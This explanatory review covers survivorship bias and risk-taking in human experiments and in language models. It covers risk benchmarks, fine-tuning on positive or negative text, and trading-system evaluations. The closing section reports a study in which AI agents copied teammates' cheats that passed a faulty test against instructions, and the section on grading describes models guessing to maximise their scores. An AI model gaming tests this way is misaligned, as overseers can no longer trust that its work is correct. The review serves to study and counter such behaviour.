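Seventeen of the 48 people in the copying group (35%) copied someone. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied someone who had held asset D. At the start, participants had chosen among simple lotteries, which measured their attitude to risk. Based on those choices, only one person in the copying group should have wanted D, but 31 chose it or copied someone who had. More risk-averse people were more likely to copy, but this evidence is weak because the group was small and the link became less clear when the researchers controlled for other traits.

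The list included everyone who had lost money on D, but participants had to click to see more than the top five. In the copying group, 29% never did, compared with only 4% of the people who saw the list without a copy button. Those who never looked past the top five saw none of D's bad results. The button may have made people less curious about failure, perhaps because they only needed to find someone to copy.

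The groups already differed somewhat in the first round, before anyone had seen a list. In that round, 15% of the baseline group chose D, compared with 27% of the other two groups combined. In the second round, these shares rose to 32.5% and 56%. About half of the final gap was therefore present from the start, so the list can account for only the rest.

Choosing D also may not have been a mistake. D has the highest average price of the four for anyone who sells within about 24 periods, and falls behind C only when both are held for longer. Baseline participants who chose D sold it after 11 periods on average, and those in the other groups after about 21. The ten extra periods raise the chance of a crash from 36% to 58%. A participant who cared only about the average should have held C to the end, but the lottery choices suggest that most participants wanted less risk than that.

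The copiers ended up taking less risk than they seemed to want, because someone who copies a person, rather than a particular choice, also copies that person's later changes of mind. The top earner from the first round switched to the much safer asset B in the second and did well with it, so the copying group had the highest average earnings.

### Success stories and false beliefs

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the hand-picked examples in popular business books influence readers. The researchers recruited 1,650 people online and analysed the answers of the 1,317 who passed comprehension checks. One group saw five college graduates who had founded billion-dollar start-ups, another saw five college dropouts who had done the same, and a third saw no examples.

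Both lists contained the same five companies, because each company had one founder who graduated and one who dropped out. Spotify's, for example, were Martin Lorentzon, a graduate, and Daniel Ek, a dropout. Participants then bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate or a dropout, and would win $1 if that founder's start-up had reached a billion dollars. Before betting, they had to acknowledge that the researchers had picked the examples to fit one side, and that founders of the other kind had also succeeded.

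| Examples shown | Bet on the graduate |
|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Five dropouts | 32% |

The choice of examples shifted the bets by 55 percentage points. Most people were at least fairly confident in their bet (85% of those who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts). Many came up with their own reasons for it, although the researchers had offered none. Some wrote that graduates succeed because finishing a degree takes persistence, and others wrote that dropouts succeed because they are more creative.

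This is strong evidence that chosen successes can create false beliefs, since the two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same five companies. It isn't evidence of risk-taking, because both bets were free and offered the same prize, so neither was the bolder choice. If leaving college is the riskier path, the graduate examples pushed people towards caution. They moved bets by 40 points compared with seeing no examples, while the dropout examples moved them by 15.

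The examples also left out more than failures, because writers of success stories choose cases by both the outcome and the trait they want to explain it with. Even a complete record of dropouts, including those who failed, couldn't show whether graduates do better, since it would contain no graduates for comparison.

### When seeing others reduced risk

In *Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets* (Gortner and van der Weele, 2019), traders who could see what others held took less risk, which seems to contradict the copy-trading experiment.

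The experiment had 28 markets and 278 participants, usually ten to a market. They traded shares in an ice-cream company and a glove company. Each ice-cream share paid 100 if the weather was hot, and each glove share paid 100 if it was cold. Hot and cold weather were equally likely. At the start of each of ten periods, every trader received ten shares in one company and none in the other. A trader who swapped half of them would have five of each and earn 500 whatever the weather.

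The researchers measured risk as exposure, the difference between how many shares of each kind a trader held at the end of a period. Someone with seven ice-cream shares and three glove shares has an exposure of 4, and earns 700 in hot weather and 300 in cold. Each share pays 50 on average, so higher exposure adds variance without raising the average payout.

In some markets, traders saw only their own holdings. In others, they also saw live updates of four peers' holdings and what each peer would earn in either weather. In some of the markets with peer information, the highest earner in each group also received a star after each period, and in others the lowest earner did. The stars were worth no money.

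| What traders saw | Average exposure in the last five periods |
|---|---|
| Own holdings only | 4.69 |
| Peers' holdings | 3.72 |
| Peers' holdings, star for the lowest earner | 3.69 |
| Peers' holdings, star for the highest earner | 4.29 |

Gortner and van der Weele estimate that seeing peers' holdings had cut exposure 27% by the last period. An earlier version with 198 people, *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets* (Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele, 2014), reported 36%. The evidence for a reduction is fairly weak. The reduction is statistically significant in an analysis that follows each market over time, but not in a stricter test that uses a single average for each market. The researchers hadn't predicted it, and it came almost entirely from men.

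Marking the highest earner with a star undid part of the reduction, mostly because exposure jumped in the last period, when some traders may have made a final attempt to win. Exposure still didn't rise above the level in markets where traders saw only their own holdings. This is surprising, because the highest earner in a group has usually held many shares of one kind and been lucky with the weather. If people just copied winners, the stars should have encouraged more risk than having no information about others.

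### Why the results differ

The 2014 version attributed much of the fall in exposure to greater risk aversion, because people who had seen their peers' holdings were more cautious in a separate task afterwards. The researchers ran eight more markets to check this, and the pattern didn't hold up.

In the 2019 version, Gortner and van der Weele suggest that traders learned from seeing that they stood out. Traders whose possible earnings differed a lot from their peers' tended to reduce their exposure in the next period. Those without information about peers showed no such pattern, since they couldn't know that they stood out. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so confirming it requires a new experiment.

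Rivalry alone doesn't predict that people will take less risk. If people hate to earn less than their peers, their safest course is to hold what their peers hold, whether that is a balanced mix or mostly ice-cream shares. This would explain why earnings within groups became somewhat more alike when traders could see their peers.

Another explanation, from Apesteguia and colleagues, is that the display showed what each trader would have earned in the weather that didn't happen. A ranking of past profits shows only that a gamble paid off, but this display also showed how much the same holdings could have lost, which may have made safer holdings more attractive. However, traders in every market could see what their own holdings would earn in either weather, so they already knew about the possible losses.

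How the information is presented probably matters too. In the copy-trading experiment, people saw a list with the biggest winners first and were invited to choose one. The trading screen showed four peers at once, with no ranking in the basic version, and few traders reported trying to copy anyone's holdings. The traders also had an obvious way to avoid all risk without lowering their average payoff, which none of the risky assets in the copy-trading experiment offered.

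### From people to machines

A high threshold pushes learners towards risk in the same way whether the learner is a participant who copies the first name on a list or a model trained only on the highest-scoring attempts, so this part of the results doesn't depend on psychology. The copiers in Heidelberg also resembled the return-conditioned agents in the gambling task, in that both copied the wins even though the record included the losses.

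Supplying the missing failures corrects a value estimator, but it might not fully work on people. In the experiments with coin flips and assets, people already knew the odds, and successful examples still appeared to influence some of them, which missing information can't fully explain. None of these experiments compared a group shown a complete ranking with a group shown the same ranking without the losers. That comparison would have measured how much the missing failures matter.

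People may not act on a warning about bias. Lifchits and colleagues found that people relied on examples they had just acknowledged were biased. A training method, however, will apply a correction for missing cases every time if a developer builds one in.

Rivalry and status are the parts least likely to carry over to learning systems. In the markets with stars, more than half the traders said they had tried at least sometimes to get the highest payoff, and almost three-quarters said they had tried to avoid the lowest. A model trained on its own rewards gains nothing from outranking others unless its developers reward it for its rank. If they do, it may learn to gamble when it is behind, because a large loss can't lower the rank of a competitor who is already last. A frequency imitator trained on the records of traders competing for a star would also copy their extra risk in the final period,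 even if nobody offered it a star.

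## What studies of language models show

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it with further training on examples, ratings or rewards. That writing probably covers winners better than losers. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, note that news coverage follows corporate activity and investors' attention, so firms that fail or quietly leave the market get less of it. They argue that models trained on such data will take less account of rare disasters, but they don't test this.

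The earlier theory doesn't settle whether such text should make a model take more or less risk. Predicting text is a kind of frequency imitation, but the text describes both choices and their results. If most stories about founders end in a fortune, the model may learn that founding a company usually pays, as a value estimator would. If most business writing is about large, established firms, the model may favour those instead. Kong and colleagues cite a study that found the second pattern, with models tending to prefer large companies when the evidence about a share conflicts. Shares in large companies are usually less volatile than shares in small ones, so this preference could make a model's investments steadier.

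### Choices with stated odds

Most tests of models' attitudes to risk use simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which averages 10. They then estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that switches well below 10 accepts lower average winnings in exchange for certainty.

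GPT-4.1 switched to the sure payment at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, presumably because a model that rejects a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 switches at about 9.5. Smaller OpenAI models changed less steadily, and GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, but by GPT-5.6 all sizes were within half a token of neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more neutral because they more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher average.

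Two recent Anthropic models didn't follow this trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on what the gamble was about. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. All of these models learned from large amounts of human writing, presumably with similar gaps, so their differences probably come mostly from later training.

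Claude Opus 5's answers also varied more with the wording and layout of the question. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time, while those of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't move. (The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.)

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing between investments, though to different degrees. The models chose between assets described by their average return and standard deviation. For example, one asset might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A chooser that subtracts some multiple of the variance from the average return will prefer the first asset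 only if that multiple is above 2.3, so a series of such choices can show how strongly a model avoids variance.

The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out calculations. This may partly explain why they look more cautious than the newest models in the token game. The task also has no obvious right answer, since an investor can reasonably accept a lower return for less risk. Adding an asset that was clearly worse than the others sometimes changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, so a single estimate of a model's caution may not apply to a different set of assets.

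Older models often made the same inconsistent choices as people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave psychologists' questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. In one pair of questions, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both questions.

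These models therefore looked cautious or bold depending on whether the question mentioned gains or losses. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about probability. They suggest that training on human feedback may explain the more human-like answers. Instructing a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only slightly more rational.

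Language models' risk preferences can be hard to measure. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared reasoning and conversational models, fitted prospect theory to the choices of seven models. Prospect theory is a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The estimated weight on losses ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Two models scored exactly 1,000, which looks more like a limit of the fitting method than a measurement.

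Gambles with stated odds can reveal a model's preference for variance, but they are poor at detecting mistaken optimism. A model trained only on accounts of successful restaurants could still calculate that a 50% chance of winning 20 is worth 10 on average. The missing failures would matter if someone asked it whether to open a restaurant, because it would have to estimate the odds itself. Evidence that new models are nearly risk-neutral in coin flips therefore doesn't show that they judge real ventures accurately.

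### Positive and negative "memories"

Zheng (2025), in *Memory and Generative AI*, tested whether the text a model learns from can change how much risk it takes. In the task, a model chooses six times between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. A good stock pays $10 three-quarters of the time, and a bad one a quarter of the time. The model doesn't know which kind it has, but it sees the stock's result after every round, even when it chose the bond, which rules out the hot stove effect.

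Zheng trained four versions of GPT-4o-mini on invented texts. One version learned from 9,987 positive financial news stories and another from 2,713 negative ones. The other two learned from restaurant reviews, one from about 4,000 positive reviews and the other from about 4,000 negative ones.

| Training texts | Positive version chose the stock | Negative version chose the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 65% | 49% |
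| Restaurant reviews | 49% | 36% |

All four versions took more risk than the averages justified. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10p − 5, which beats the bond only when p is above 80%. When the stock has had one more win than losses, p is 75%, and when it has had two more, p is 90%. If good and bad stocks are equally common, a chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff will pick the stock in only about 21% of rounds.

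The positive versions also took more risk in five other tests. In one, the model divided money between a fund that follows the S&P 500 and safe government bills. When Zheng multiplied the money by 100, the positive versions invested proportionally more in the fund. The version trained on negative news invested only 76 times as much, and the one trained on negative reviews only 69 times.

These results show that training on cheerful or gloomy text can change a model's choices, but they don't show that missing failures are the cause. Restaurant reviews also changed the model's investments, even though a good review doesn't describe a bold decision that paid off or leave out people who made the same decision and failed. This suggests that the tone of the text was responsible. Much of the reviews' effect appeared only when Zheng showed the model another text just before it chose. Without that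 text, the version trained on positive reviews chose the stock 52% of the time, and the version trained on negative reviews chose it 46% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the models became more optimistic or more willing to take risks. In a related experiment, Zheng showed eight GPT models a picture before each choice. The models were 17.7% more likely to choose the stock after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones, but their estimates of the chance that the stock was good barely changed. Zheng concludes that the pictures changed the models' attitude to risk and not their beliefs. But Zheng also suggests that the training texts had their effect because the model learned to predict happy endings, which would be mistaken optimism. When models reasoned in writing before they chose, their decisions became almost rational, so the effect may be weaker in models that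 reason by default.

### Inflated trading results

Leaving bankrupt companies out of a test can raise a trading system's score without changing how it trades the remaining shares. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a fairer test of investing strategies that use language models. It covers about twenty years, includes companies that later left the stock market, and chooses shares from lists that were accurate at the time. Many earlier tests used fewer than ten shares over less than a year, often well-known winners such as Tesla and Amazon.

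Researchers repeated an earlier test of FinMem, a trading system built on a language model. Its developers had reported a 62% return on Tesla shares over six months. In the repeat, FinMem earned 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-4o-mini. Survivorship bias can't explain the gap, because both tests used the same stock over the same period. The drop shows how unstable the results of short tests are. Even in longer tests, survivorship bias is probably a modest part of the problem, since it adds only about one percentage point a year to the average returns of mutual funds.

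The next table comes from FINSABER's broader test, which repeatedly picked five shares at random, 91 in all. FinAgent is another trading system built on a language model, and ARIMA is a traditional statistical forecasting method. The largest fall is the biggest drop from a peak, averaged across shares and periods.

| Strategy | Annual return | Annual volatility | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 27.4% | 35.1% |
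| ARIMA | 6.9% | 17.5% | 21.7% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Both language-model systems took less risk than buying and holding the same shares, perhaps because they sometimes stayed out of the market. But they took more risk than ARIMA and earned less. Li and colleagues found that the systems were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell. A general appetite for risk would explain the aggression in falling markets but not the caution in rising ones, so the main problem seems to be bad timing.

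FINSABER changed the number of stocks, the length of the test and the treatment of delisted companies together, so it can't isolate the effect of adding failed companies back. It also left the models' training unchanged, so it can't show whether the systems' risk-taking in falling markets came from training data that overrepresented winners.

Knowing the direction of the bias can still help when data on the missing companies is unavailable. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tested trading strategies that language models had discovered. It used a list of current shares, which left out nearly all delisted companies, and found no clear advantage. The paper argues that leaving out those companies should have made the strategies look better, and that the bias therefore can't explain the disappointing result. However, the omission would also make holding the same shares look better, so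 the bias need not favour active trading over holding.

### Successes and failures in training and memory

Developers can train a model only on its successes, but they can also give it a memory of past attempts to consult. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* that basic memory systems prioritize recent episodes with high rewards. An agent with such a memory will mostly see its successes, even if the memory still stores every failure.

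Chergui and colleagues built a memory that gives extra weight to past failures and tested it on agents that negotiate over a mobile network's resources. Compared with agents that had no memory, these agents cut delays to a fifth and saved about 40% more energy. The comparison doesn't show how much remembering failures contributed, because the other agents couldn't remember successes either, and the new memory also changed how quickly old episodes lost weight. Comparing agents that remember only successes with agents that remember both would be more informative. The delay and energy results also don't show whether remembering failures made the agents more careful.

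None of these studies varied the share of failures in a language model's training data and then measured how much risk the model took. Zheng's experiment comes closest, but it varied the tone of the texts. A direct test could train copies of one model on different sets of invented stories about risky ventures. The ventures and style would be the same in every set, but one set would include no failures, another half the true share, and a third the full share.

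Each copy would then face two kinds of choice, one in which the experimenter stated the odds and another in which the model had to judge them from what it had learned. If the copies differed only in the second kind, mistaken optimism would be the likely cause. If the copy trained without examples of failure also gambled more when it was told the odds, it would seem to have acquired a taste for risk. Such a taste is possible. Buchanan and Foster used further training to give a model several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched those levels.

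### Grading that rewards guessing

Scoring can encourage a model to take risks even when every failure is recorded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while an abstention scores 0, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

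Guessing has the better average score under these rules, so it isn't risk-seeking. But it is bad for a user who loses more from a wrong answer than from no answer, such as a patient asking about the dose of a drug. There was a similar error in the value estimator, which counted the closed firms' losses as zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then scores on average

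p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering helps the model only when its confidence is above the threshold. The table shows what happens when the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

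(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Training only on right answers has an even stronger effect than grading. Suppose a model faces 1,000 hard questions. It abstains on 500 at random and guesses on the rest, getting 150 right and 350 wrong. A developer who keeps only the right answers discards the abstentions along with the wrong answers. A model that imitates the remaining data always guesses, and gets about 300 questions right and 700 wrong. Its success rate rises from 15% to 30%, in line with Russo's theorem, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, its total score falls from −200 to −400.

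Kalai and colleagues make a theoretical argument and don't test the new scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments measured accuracy and abstention, so they don't show whether the models also became more careful with investments or other risky choices.

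A penalty works only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and notes that the rule provides an incentive but not this knowledge. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and a model believes it has a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%. It will answer and, under Kalai and colleagues' rule, lose 0.6 points on average. Failures missing from the training data could cause this kind of overconfidence, in which case better grading would have to be combined with more accurate estimates.

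### Copying a teammate's cheating

Language-model agents may also copy behaviour that they know has failed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

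Most of the experiments used agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see the code their teammates had already submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

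Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats still cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when they also saw a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater. One possible reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the faulty test.

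The experiments measured cheating, not risk-taking. Cheating reliably passed the visible tests while honest code reliably failed them, so an agent aiming only to pass might have cheated because that was safer. The agents also copied examples they saw while working, without any change to their training.

The results are still relevant to how developers filter data. Nearly all the accepted work on these problems would be cheating, so training a model only on accepted work would teach it to cheat. Adding the rejected work might not solve this, because some of it would be cheating that a reviewer had caught, and a model that simply copies its examples would learn from that too. Honest failures could also encourage cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

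Warnings worked better than rejection, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. The number fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat and to 2 after a second warning. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Vaid suggests that systems should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that researchers should test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the cheats from spreading. Removing them would use selection on outcomes as a safeguard. This might protect agents that copy whatever they see, but an agent that tries to work out which methods the reviewer allows would lose the examples of rejected methods it needs.
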